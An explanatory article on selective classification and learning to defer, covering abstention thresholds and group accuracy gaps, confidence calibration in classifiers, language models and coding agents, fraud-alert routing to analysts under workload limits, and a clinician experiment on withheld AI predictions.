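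Abstaining could be expected to narrow such gaps, since the weakest group makes more than its share of the errors. The researchers tested this against a benchmark that keeps as many right and wrong answers as the real system but picks them at random, regardless of group. Suppose a system decides 900 common cases with 90% accuracy and 100 rare ones with 60%, giving 870 right answers and 130 wrong ones. If a threshold keeps 580 of the right answers and 26 of the wrong ones, the benchmark keeps the same numbers of each, chosen at random.

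| Invented example | Common cases | Rare cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Benchmark: 40 right and 8 wrong rare answers kept | 97% | 83% | 13 points |
| Biased score: 25 right and 14 wrong rare answers kept | 98% | 64% | 34 points |

The last two rows have the same overall accuracy and coverage, so a team that checked only the averages could not tell them apart. The real systems did substantially worse than the benchmark for the worst-performing groups.

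The distribution of confidence within each group explains this. Jones and colleagues gave each case a margin, which is the confidence score if the answer is right and minus that score if it is wrong. Raising the threshold removes the cases with margins nearest zero. If a group's margins form a bell curve centered above zero, its accuracy starts above 50% and rises, because the removed cases include a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. If the curve is centered below zero, accuracy starts below 50% and falls. For example, with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 1, accuracy rises from 93% to 99% in a group centered at 1.5 and falls from 40% to 32% in a group centered at −0.25.

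The researchers proved this for every symmetric distribution that is "left-log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of its cumulative probability is concave below the mean, as it is for many common distributions. On CelebA, the worst group had started below 50%, which is consistent with the proof. The proof does not cover Waterbirds or CheXpert-device, where the worst groups started above 50% but had asymmetric margin distributions.

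A group can start with accuracy above 50% and still fall behind. To do at least as well as the random benchmark, the worst group needs many more borderline cases than the others. If its error rate is four times theirs, the density of its margins at zero must also be at least four times theirs. Otherwise, the first cases removed include too few of the group's errors to match the benchmark.

Retraining the models with a method called group DRO was an effective remedy. Group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst, instead of the average loss. After retraining, the groups had much more similar accuracy before abstention, and the worst group's accuracy improved steadily as coverage fell, at close to the benchmark's rate. The method requires a group label on every training example.

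Two groups in MultiNLI were exceptions and lost accuracy at very low coverage. The researchers read the 20 highest-confidence examples from those groups and found that 17 had the wrong label in the dataset, so some of the apparent confident errors were correct answers.

### Five sources of the shortfall

Bad ranking is only one reason a threshold performs worse than expected. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compared real systems with one that orders cases perfectly. If a model is right on 60% of cases, with perfect ordering it could decide those cases without error. At 80% coverage it would have to accept some wrong answers, and its best possible accuracy would be 60/80, or 75%. The shortfall is this ideal accuracy minus the system's actual accuracy. For the ten cases above, it is 20 points at 50% coverage and zero at 80%.

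Rabanser and Papernot proved an upper limit on the shortfall that is the sum of five terms.

| Source | What goes wrong | How they examined it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The input does not settle the right answer | Artificial data with more and less overlap; photos that human labelers disagreed about | Better labels, but nothing removes true ambiguity |
| Weak model | The model is too simple for the task | Small and large networks on the same photos | A larger model |
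| Wrong order | Wrong answers score above right ones | Four confidence scores on the same kinds of network | Ensembles and, to a lesser degree, self-adaptive training |
| Small samples | The team sets and tests the threshold on too few cases | A mathematical bound | More checked cases: four times as many halve the uncertainty |
| Practical faults | Training stops short of the best fit, or live data change | Distorted photos; slides from another hospital | Better training and data closer to live use |

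The terms overlap, so they don't show exactly how much each cause contributes. A larger model often ranks its answers better and gets more of them right. The researchers compared two versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, on the multi-subject exam MMLU. Accuracy was 60% for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one, and the shortfall, averaged over all coverage levels, was 10.7 points and 8.2 points respectively. For the smaller model, the shortfall was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter of questions and 31.6 on the noisiest. The researchers sorted the questions by how far people and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter may include questions that are hard but have a clear answer.

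The comparison of confidence scores is the most useful part for a team that already has a model. The baseline score was the network's largest output probability. Temperature scaling, the usual method of recalibration, divides the network's raw outputs by a single number before turning them into probabilities. It consistently reduced calibration error but left the shortfall largely unchanged. With two possible answers, it can't change how cases rank by confidence, and with three or more it does so only for rare combinations of outputs. Self-adaptive training, which relabels doubtful examples as the network learns, reduced the shortfall slightly. The largest reduction came from averaging the outputs of five networks trained from different random starting points, which changed the ranking of cases.

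The researchers also trained a small second network to predict the first one's mistakes from its internal signals. If the second network does better than the confidence score, the score leaves out information that could improve the ranking. On CIFAR-10, an easy set of photographs, the second network added almost nothing for any method. On a set of 196 car models, it did better than the confidence score for every method except the ensemble. The Texas confidence score also comes from a separate model of this general kind.

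### When live data differ from training data

A threshold chosen on past cases depends on future ones being similar. Rabanser and Papernot tested models on data that broke this assumption. They corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of damage, including blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. They also tested a model that detects cancer in tissue slides on slides from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. As the data moved further from the training set, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below what a perfect ranking of cases would achieve. Because that ideal already allows for the model's overall accuracy, the growing gap means the confidence scores had become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

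Snoek and colleagues had already reported in 2019 that many measures of uncertainty become less reliable on shifted data. A deferral threshold therefore works less well just when errors become more common. In the earlier example of a firm with a new form, the probability threshold sent 2,400 cases a day to reviewers instead of 600, because confidence fell as errors rose. If confidence had stayed high, the queue would have stayed at about 600 and the extra errors would have gone through. Managers who watched only the length of the queue would have seen no sign of trouble.

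### Confidence in language models

Classifiers like those above produce a probability for each possible answer. With a language model, a team can ask the model for its confidence or compute it from the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested stated confidence by giving six sets of questions to 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, with a preregistered analysis plan. The models' average stated confidence was 88% and their average accuracy was 79%.

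The average hides the hard-easy effect, a pattern that psychologists described in people in the 1970s. The models were overconfident on law-school logic questions, where they were right 59% of the time, and underconfident on easier science questions. Only 86 of the 230 logic questions remained after data cleaning, so that set is small. To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and minimum age. The models then stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and the researchers calculated the true probability from US life tables. For a guess within one year, the average stated probability was 34.2% and the true one was 9.6%. For a guess within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

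Confidence therefore falls too little on hard cases, which a threshold is supposed to send to reviewers. The effect also limits recalibration, because the same stated 85% can be too high for a logic question and too low for a science question. A single correction fitted to both would be wrong for each.

Models that reason at length before answering did much better on the age questions. The correlation between stated and true probability averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for six chat models. The reasoning models were generally larger, and all the models may have seen the life tables in training, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Newer models have since replaced most of the 11, so the 88% and 79% figures describe that generation and not necessarily current models.

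Studies differ on whether stated or computed confidence is better. For three of the models, Michael and colleagues found that the two were similarly calibrated, with stated confidence slightly ahead. They cautioned that a model that has already written "the answer is C" in its reasoning will give the letter C a very high probability. By contrast, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small open models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. It also reports that a measure computed from the spread of a model's word probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better. These findings are compatible, because a score can be well calibrated on average and still rank cases poorly. Stated numbers also make it hard to adjust a cutoff finely, because many cases tie. In the age test, 91% of the chat models'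 answers were multiples of 5%.

Coding agents provide a harder test, because they have to predict the result of many steps. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 software repair tasks to agents built on three models that were at the frontier in early 2026. A second agent using the same model estimated the chance that the repair was correct in three conditions: before any work began, after reading the finished repair, and after reading it with instructions to look for bugs.

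| Model | Tasks solved | Average predicted success, finished repair | AUROC before work | AUROC, finished repair | AUROC, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The predictions are far too high, and an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58 means that reading the finished repair hardly helped to sort good repairs from bad ones. With 100 tasks, the differences between the AUROC columns could be due to chance. Confidence fell during the work on 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT's, but by about as much when the repair succeeded as when it failed.

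Across the three models, 72% of the failed repairs were given a 70% or higher chance of success in the ordinary review. A company that automatically accepted repairs at or above that cutoff would have accepted all of these without a person reading them.

### What each remedy catches

Recalibration is easy and corrects the overall level of predicted probabilities very well. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve from GPT's predictions to its actual success rate, and calibration error fell from 42 points to 1. A curve of this kind doesn't change the order of the predictions, so AUROC would stay at 0.58, and the recalibrated model would be close to a predictor that gives every patient the same 10% risk. Recalibration is worthwhile when the cutoff is set by weighing the harm of errors against the burden of review, as in Chow's rule. It makes almost no difference to a percentile threshold, which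 uses only the order. Some methods even do harm by losing part of that order, and Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning for this reason, since it replaces a range of scores with one value.

Training can change how a model's answers rank by confidence, as well as its overall level of confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training a language model to state calibrated confidence made it uncertain on questions it got wrong, where it had been confident before, without reducing its accuracy. The model probably already had information about its mistakes and learned to use it when stating its confidence. A team that buys access to someone else's model usually can't train it this way.

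Ensembles improved ranking the most in Rabanser and Papernot's tests, but they required running five models. They detect errors through disagreement among their members, so they miss errors that all the members share. In 87% of cases, the three agents' models agreed before the coding tasks began on whether the repair would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Networks trained on the same CelebA photographs would probably all learn the same link between blond hair and women.

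At best, asking a reviewer model to look for bugs cut the share of failed repairs that were given a high chance of success from 72% to 45%, and it raised the cost of a review from 23 cents to 52. For GPT, the instruction lowered predictions about equally for good and bad repairs, which recalibration could have done for less money. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered them more for bad repairs, though the sample was too small to be sure.

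Detectors of unfamiliar inputs compare each new case with the training data and flag those that look different. They address changes in live data, and Rabanser and Papernot recommend them but did not measure how many errors they would catch. Expert review of the answers flagged by the Texas code for unfamiliar words changed very little, so unusual answers are not necessarily scored wrongly. A detector also misses cases that look ordinary, such as an X-ray that shows fluid and no drain, or a blond man in CelebA, where the training set already contained 1,387 blond men.

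Checking accuracy by group at the threshold in use would reveal the problem that Jones and colleagues found, and group DRO then fixes much of it. Both methods require someone to have thought of the groups and labeled them, and the groups have to be large enough to measure. The Waterbirds training set, which combines pictures of birds with separate backgrounds, had only 56 water birds on a land background.

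The remaining option is to have people review some confident cases anyway, as Texas does with its random sample. This catches few of the errors, but it lets managers estimate the error rate without relying on the confidence score. Suppose a system decides 8,000 cases a day above its threshold and gets 2% wrong. Reviewing a random 5% of them takes 400 reviews, finds about 8 of the 160 errors, and estimates the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. If a change in the data pushed the rate to 5%, reviewers would find about 20 errors in the day's sample, and managers would know that something was wrong.

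A simple random sample contains too few cases from small groups to estimate their error rates well. Blond men made up 0.85% of the CelebA training photographs, so 400 random cases from a similar stream would include three or four of them. Reviewing a fixed number from each known group takes little more work and gives a usable estimate for each. To find groups that nobody has identified, reviewers have to look for what the errors they find have in common.

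## Bank fraud alerts: learning when to defer, and to whom

A bank that passes fraud alerts to analysts needs to know how likely its model is to be wrong and how likely the analyst is to be right. A confidence score contains no information about the analyst's accuracy, even if it ranks the model's mistakes well.

Suppose two alerts arrive and an analyst has time for one.

| Alert | Chance the model is right | Chance the analyst is right | Gain from a review |
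|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 62% | 2 points |
| B | 80% | 98% | 18 points |

A rule based on confidence sends alert A to the analyst because the model's confidence is lower on A than on B. This raises the expected number of correct decisions from 1.40 to 1.42, while sending alert B instead raises it to 1.58. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove more generally that if one of two decision-makers can take only a fixed share of the cases, the best policy assigns it the cases where its advantage over the other is largest.

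Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced this approach, which they called learning to defer, in *Predict Responsibly*. In their example, a model is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment and passes any case that might be one to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should decide even when it is unsure. They also proved that when the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case, learning to defer reduces to the older method of applying a fixed penalty for each deferral. For example, if an analyst is right 90% of the time on every kind of case, review helps most where the model is least confident, so ranking cases by confidence alone is correct.

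Routing by confidence therefore assumes that people find all cases equally hard. That is probably false in Texas, where human readers agreed with each other less often on the low-confidence short answers.

### The objective and the best rule

Let x be what the system knows about a case, y the right decision, f(x) the model's decision and m the analyst's. A second function, d(x), equals 1 if the case goes to the analyst and 0 if the model keeps it. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the error rate of the whole system, in slightly different notation, as

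L = E[ (1 − d(x)) · 1{f(x) ≠ y} + d(x) · 1{m ≠ y} ]

E means the average over all cases, and 1{...} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. Each case adds an error if whoever decides it gets it wrong. To make L as small as possible, the model should always give the likeliest answer, and the case should go to the analyst when

P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y = k | x), taking the maximum over the possible answers k.

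The left side is the analyst's chance of being right on a case that looks like x, and the right side is the best possible model's chance. This is Chow's rule with a review cost of zero and a reviewer error rate that varies from case to case. Mozannar and Sontag note that a review cost is easy to add. An analyst can beat the best possible model by knowing something that isn't in x, such as what the customer said on the phone.

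The rule sends both alerts in the example to the analyst because it assumes that the analyst has time for both. When reviews are limited, choosing which alerts to send depends on the size of each gain as well as whether it is positive.

### A loss that a network can learn from

A neural network can't easily learn from L. Training changes the network's weights in small steps that lower the loss, but L counts mistakes, so most small steps leave it unchanged. Researchers instead train on a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the decisions that minimize it also minimize L.

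Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The network gives every answer a score, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. If s(k) is the share of answer k, the loss on one training case is

−log s(y) − 1{m = y} · log s(defer)

The first term rewards the network for giving a large share to the right answer, and the second rewards it for giving a large share to "defer", but only on cases that the expert got right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that this surrogate is consistent. If q is the expert's chance of being right, the ideal share of "defer" is q/(1+q) and the ideal share of answer k is P(y = k | x)/(1+q). Because the denominators are the same, "defer" has the largest share exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the model. For alert B, the ideal shares are 49.5% for "defer", 40.4% for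 the more likely answer and 10.1% for the other answer.

The loss that Madras and colleagues used is not consistent. When Mozannar and Sontag adapted it to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the system learned never to defer. The model's training loss fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so keeping every case eventually gave the lower loss.

A simpler alternative, and the main one, was to train one model for the task and another to predict when the expert is right, then compare the first model's confidence with the expert's predicted chance of being right. This is also consistent, so the methods differ mainly when data or model size is limited. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who was always right on some categories of photograph and guessed on the rest. With the full training set, their method did about one point better on average. With only 2,000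 training photographs and an expert who knew five categories, it reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the simpler method.

Part of the advantage can come from specialization. A small model trained together with the deferral rule can ignore cases the expert handles well and focus on the rest. On artificial data designed to show this, the combined system gained 6.4 points over the comparison of probabilities (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1). Consistency doesn't guarantee such gains, because it assumes an unlimited choice of models. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that the early surrogates can fail within a limited family of models, even when some model and deferral rule in that family would together make no mistakes.

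Better accuracy for the combined system can also hide a wider gap in error rates between groups. Mozannar and Sontag tested the comparison of probabilities on tweets, with a simulated reviewer who had a 90% chance of being right on each tweet. The model alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English at a rate 22.6 percentage points higher than other tweets. The gap was 3 points for the reviewer alone and 44.9 points for the two together.

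### Recovering the analyst's chance of being right

A bank with one review slot has to compare a gain of 2 points with a gain of 18, so it needs a usable estimate of q. Mozannar and Sontag's network provides one indirectly. If the share of "defer" is s, then q = s/(1−s). For alert B, q is 0.495/0.505, or 98%. But if the share is 60%, the formula gives a probability of 150%.

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, simulated an expert who was right on 75% of photographs in five CIFAR-10 categories and guessed at random on the other five. The system's estimate of the expert's chance of being right exceeded 100% for 39.4% of the test photographs. The deferral decisions could still be right, since they depend only on which option has the largest share, but the estimates were useless for deciding which of two deferrals mattered more.

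Their remedy replaces the single set of shares with separate yes-or-no questions, one for each answer and one for whether the expert would be right. Each question gets its own probability, which can't exceed 100%. On the same photographs, the calibration error for the expert's chance of being right was 3.0%, compared with 7.6% for the older method with its impossible values capped at 100%. The new loss is also consistent, and in tests on hate speech, galaxies and skin lesions it was about as accurate as the old one or better.

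### DeCCaF: one team, many alerts

Banks have more than one analyst, and analysts make different mistakes. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed for this situation, the deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework (DeCCaF). Seven of the eight authors worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

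They tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of one million artificial applications to open a bank account, generated from anonymized real ones. About 1.1% are fraudulent, and the mix of applications changes from month to month. A first model, trained on the first three months, flags suspicious applications. DeCCaF then assigns each flagged application to one of nine analysts or to a second model, and that analyst or model accepts or rejects it. Set to flag 5% of honest applicants, the first model caught 52% of frauds in the later months. The other 48% were accepted without review, so DeCCaF could not affect them.

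Rejecting an honest applicant and accepting a fraudster do different amounts of harm. Let λ be the harm of a wrong rejection divided by the harm of an accepted fraud, and p the chance that an application is fraudulent. Measured in accepted frauds, the average harm is (1−p)λ for rejecting and p for accepting, so rejecting is less harmful when p is above λ/(1+λ). Alves and colleagues didn't know the two harms, so they inferred λ from the first model's threshold, which they had set to catch as many frauds as possible while flagging 5% of honest applicants. They got 0.057, which means that one accepted fraud does as much harm as about 18 wrong rejections, and that an application with more than a 5.4% chance of fraud should be rejected. A different model would have given a different λ, as they acknowledge, so they also tested values five times smaller and five times larger.

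They build the costs into training by giving each fraudulent application a weight of 1 and each honest one a weight of λ. With λ at 0.057, this raises the predicted probabilities of fraud. An application with a 10% chance of being fraudulent gets a weighted probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.057), or 66%, and the model rejects it.

DeCCaF then estimates how often each analyst would be right. Earlier methods for teams generally assumed that every expert had labelled every training case, which for nine analysts means nine times the work. A bank's records usually show only one analyst's decision per alert. Alves and colleagues train a single model for the whole team, which takes the details of the application and the analyst's identity and estimates the chance that this analyst decides correctly. The model can learn patterns the analysts share from everyone's decisions together, while the identity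 input lets it adjust for individual differences.

They train the fraud model separately from this one because a model that specializes in the alerts it expects to keep performs badly on the others, and it would have to decide those whenever analysts were off sick. This is a strong objection to joint training in any workplace where staffing varies, although separate training gives up the gains that Mozannar and Sontag found with small models and little data.

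### Assigning alerts under workload limits

The last step assigns a whole batch of alerts at once. Each analyst has a fixed number of places in the batch, and each alert must go to exactly one analyst or to the model. A general-purpose solver searches for the assignment that maximizes the sum of the estimated probabilities that each decision will be correct. Alves and colleagues found no significant improvement from running it for longer than 60 seconds.

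Assigning a batch together can be much better than assigning alerts one by one. Suppose two analysts each have one place left.

| Alert | Analyst 1 right | Analyst 2 right |
|---|---|---|
| C | 95% | 94% |
| D | 90% | 60% |

If alert C comes first and goes to the best available analyst, analyst 1 takes it and analyst 2 gets alert D. The expected number of correct decisions is then 1.55. Swapping the assignments raises it to 1.84, because analyst 2 is nearly as good as analyst 1 on C but much worse on D.

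Wu and colleagues show that the best policy under such limits amounts to subtracting a penalty from each decision-maker's score. With a penalty of 10 points for analyst 1, alert C scores 85 with analyst 1 and 94 with analyst 2, while alert D scores 80 and 60, so C correctly goes to analyst 2 and D to analyst 1. Their method raises a decision-maker's penalty whenever that decision-maker receives more than their intended share of cases. It can therefore handle cases as they arrive, whereas DeCCaF needs the whole batch first.

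DeCCaF limits the number of alerts assigned but not how long they wait, so a queue can still build up within a batch. The published method also handles costs incorrectly, because its solver adds up the weighted probabilities as if every alert mattered equally. With λ at 0.057, the average cost at stake, p + (1−p)λ, is 0.15 for an application with a 10% chance of fraud and 0.08 for one with a 2% chance. The same improvement in weighted probability is therefore worth about twice as much on the more suspicious application, so when analysts are scarce, the assignment with the highest total isn't always the one with the lowest cost. Multiplying each probability by the cost at stake would correct this.

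Workload limits reduce accuracy, but good routing can recover much of the loss. In *Probabilistic learning to defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro tested a system on medical images, using three experts who were right 91%, 87% and 99% of the time and a model that was right 82% of the time. Without limits, the system sent every image to the best expert and was 99.4% accurate. When the images were shared almost equally among the experts and the model, it was 96.4% accurate. Assigning the same shares at random would have given about 90%.

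### The fraud results

Alves and colleagues ran six scenarios, combining two settings of the first model (flagging 5% or 15% of honest applicants) with three values of λ. They compared DeCCaF with four alternatives: rejecting every alert, letting the second model decide every alert, assigning alerts at random, and a 2023 extension of Verma and Nalisnick's one-vs-all method to teams. The extension uses a separate model for each analyst and gives each alert to the best analyst who still has capacity. The table shows the average cost of mistakes per 100 alerts, where one accepted fraud counts as 1.

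| Honest applicants flagged | λ | Reject all | Model alone | Random | One-vs-all | DeCCaF | DeCCaF's saving over one-vs-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 6% |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 | 6% |
| 5% | 0.285 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 | 8% |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 15% |
| 15% | 0.057 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 10% |
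| 15% | 0.285 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 | 7% |

Alves and colleagues report an average cut of 8.4% in the cost of mistakes. This is apparently relative to one-vs-all, since the savings in the last column, calculated from their rounded figures, average about 9%. Savings relative to random assignment range from 1% to 19%. One-vs-all did no better than random assignment in three of the six scenarios, so a learned deferral rule isn't necessarily worth using.

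Each scenario had 25 runs, from five random draws of the training data and five sets of workload limits. DeCCaF beat one-vs-all in 52% to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario. The 52% comes from the top row, which has the lowest value of λ, and where DeCCaF also beat random assignment in only 56% of runs. At this value of λ, the models of the analysts had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning they were worse than chance at telling an analyst's right decisions from wrong ones. Alves and colleagues suggest that a method can still gain in these conditions by choosing well which alerts the second model decides.

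If an accepted fraud costs 1,000 dollars, in the second row DeCCaF saves about 6 dollars an alert compared with random assignment, for the same amount of human work. It saves about 12 dollars an alert compared with the model alone, but analysts have to review nine alerts in ten. The published costs don't include their pay, and at 10 dollars a review, about three quarters of the saving would go to wages.

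### How far the simulation can be trusted

The nine analysts are simulated with formulas. For each one, Alves and colleagues drew random weights that set how the details of an application, the first model's score and the applicant's age affected the chance of a mistake. They set each analyst's average cost near that of the second model, with some spread, and capped it at 70% of the cost of rejecting everything. These choices are sensible, and more realistic than an expert who knows some categories perfectly and guesses on the rest. But they make the analysts about as good as the model on average, with different strengths, and routing helps most under those conditions. Real analysts might all struggle with the same applications. CoDoC, a deferral system for breast scans, avoids this problem by learning from the decisions of real radiologists.

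The 25 runs also understate the uncertainty. Each scenario used a single team of nine analysts, so the runs show how the result varies with training data and workloads but not with different analysts. The experiment fixed the second model's share at about a tenth of the alerts so that the test would cover all the analysts. It therefore provides much stronger evidence about which analyst should get an alert than about whether an alert needs an analyst.

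A real bank would also have trouble finding out who was right. The dataset records whether every application was fraudulent, including those the analysts rejected. But when a bank rejects an applicant, there is no account on which fraud could later appear, so wrong rejections are hard to detect. A model trained on the bank's own records could learn to predict which analysts agree with past decisions instead of which are right.

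The authors' employer stood to benefit from a good result, and three of the authors had helped create the dataset. The same group made both the method and the simulated analysts it works with, so it would be useful to rerun the experiment with differently constructed analysts. Anyone can do this, because the code and dataset are public.

Analysts and fraud both change over time. A fixed estimate of an analyst's accuracy does not account for tiredness late in a shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) tries to include it by letting the deferral rule depend on how much work the person has already done, though it too relies on simulated performance. Nguyen and colleagues warn that analysts who are sent only one type of case may lose skill at the others. Alves and colleagues worry that the best analyst would get the hardest alerts and then look worse in performance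 reviews. They suggest regularly giving each analyst some randomly chosen alerts, which would make the comparison fair and provide new data for retraining, as the random sample does in Texas.

### Learning from fewer expert labels

DeCCaF works with whatever decisions a bank already has. If a bank has to pay for expert answers, it matters which ones it requests. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) start with cases whose right answers are known and ask at most one expert about each. Their method picks an expert at random, then requests that expert's answer with a probability that depends on how much the remaining candidate routing rules disagree. An answer that had a one-in-twenty chance of being requested counts twenty times, which keeps the estimates unbiased.

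In their tests, this matched the accuracy of asking every expert about every case while using fewer than 40% as many answers, and the reduction grew with the number of experts. Their analysis of how many answers the method needs assumes that at least one expert is right on every case. That is plausible for a large and varied panel, but the model and all nine analysts could miss a new kind of fraud.

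Other methods fill in the missing answers. Nguyen and colleagues alternate between estimating what each expert would have said and updating the models with those estimates. The 96.4% result above came from training data in which each expert had labelled only half the images. Mozannar and Sontag trained a model on 5,000 photographs to predict when a typical human labeller would be wrong, then used its predictions for the 50,000 photographs without human labels. The combined system was right on 96.3% of test photographs, compared with 95.2% for the labeller alone. The simpler method of comparing two probabilities reached 95.1%, so combining a person and a model that way did not improve accuracy.

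### Switching rules when conditions change

A learned deferral rule relies on estimates of how well the model and the human reviewers perform, and a change in the data can make both unreliable. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on DeCCaF, propose keeping several deferral policies and choosing among them according to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen too little relevant data. If a new type of application appears, the estimates of which analyst handles it best may be useless, and a simpler rule would be safer. They report that two versions of this approach beat the leading alternatives on fraud detection and were better calibrated, while still allowing for unequal error costs, few human labels and workload limits. The choice of policy depends on the measure of uncertainty, which can also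 fail when the data change.

Some researchers doubt that training a deferral rule is worth the trouble. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared the two approaches on a large set of eye-disease data, including data unlike the training set, and concluded that deferring by the model's uncertainty may be a promising choice. Unlike plain confidence routing, the method in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) also takes account of the reviewer's skill. It uses conformal prediction to list the plausible answers for a case, with a chosen probability that the list includes the right one, and then picks the expert who is best at telling those answers apart.

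None of these papers reports a deployment in which a learned rule assigned live alerts to a bank's own analysts. A bank could test such a rule by using it to route half its alerts for a few months, routing the other half at random to the same analysts with the same workloads, and comparing the losses. It could also use the random half to check whether the estimates of each analyst were still accurate.

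## Clinicians told that the AI withheld its answer

Each rule described so far needs an estimate of how often the reviewer is right. Designers usually base it on decisions people made without AI, which assumes that reviewers decide deferred cases as they would if the system did not exist. But reviewers may know that the system withheld its answer, may see its answers to related questions, and may face a queue with no easy cases.

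Researchers tested the assumption on 259 clinicians at US hospitals, about three quarters of them physicians and the rest nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians had to diagnose and treat acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer supply the blood with enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide from it. The experiment covered three causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient can have any combination of them, or none.

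### How the researchers hid the wrong predictions

The researchers wrote 45 case summaries based on real patients. Each summary included a medical history, an examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. At least four physicians reviewed each patient's full record to determine the correct diagnoses. A decision-support tool scored each possible cause from 0 to 100, with 50 or more meaning it was probably present.

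There were 135 predictions in total. The tool's average accuracy was 10% on 28 of them and 91% on the other 107. The researchers withheld the 28, which they could do only because they knew the right diagnoses. A real system would have to rely on a confidence score, so it would show some confident errors and hide some right answers. Because the researchers didn't rely on a score, any change in the clinicians' decisions came from the withholding itself and not from a poor score.

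Each clinician worked through nine cases online. The first three had no AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see only the reliable ones. For each withheld prediction, clinicians saw a message that the tool was deferring to them. Before starting, they had to correctly answer a question to show they understood that a withheld prediction could be positive or negative and that they should use their own judgment.

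The first four rows of the table cover the 28 unreliable predictions, and the last covers the 107 reliable ones.

| Measure | No AI | All predictions shown | Unreliable ones withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Treatment right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment right, reliable predictions | 76% | 81% | 83% |

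Wrong AI predictions made clinicians miss more needed treatments and give more unneeded ones. When the AI withheld those predictions, unneeded treatment fell back to the level seen without AI, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. Compared with no AI, withholding raised missed treatments by 35% and missed diagnoses by 18%. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the drop in treatment accuracy from 62% to 55% was not.

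Withholding was still the best of the three arrangements overall. When the two sets of predictions are weighted by size, treatment accuracy was about 73% with no AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with the unreliable ones withheld. If clinicians had treated the withheld conditions as they did without AI, the last figure would have been about 79%. A designer who made that usual assumption would have overestimated the team's accuracy by about 1.5 points and would not have expected the extra missed treatments.

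### Why accuracy can hold while misses rise

Accuracy counts a missed illness and a false alarm as one error each, so a rise in one can cancel a fall in the other. Suppose clinicians judge 100 conditions, of which 50 are present (these numbers are invented but close to the study's diagnostic results).

| | No AI | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses missed, out of 50 | 16 | 19 |
| False alarms, out of 50 | 18 | 17 |
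| Accuracy | 66% | 64% |

Accuracy falls by only two percentage points, but misses rise by 19%. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, total harm rises by 16%, from 178 units to 207.

The researchers suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, despite the question they had answered. Suppose the tool gives heart failure a score of 85 and COPD a score of 20, and defers on pneumonia. The clinician is now thinking about heart failure, which explains the symptoms, and can easily overlook pneumonia. This would explain why misses rose but false alarms did not.

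Clinicians answered without AI only in their first three cases, so tiredness or haste later in the survey would look like an effect of the AI. The comparison between the two AI groups is more reliable because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random. Missed treatments were about equal in those groups (41% and 42%). The experiment therefore shows clearly that withholding wrong predictions did not reduce missed treatments, but it gives weaker evidence that withholding caused them.

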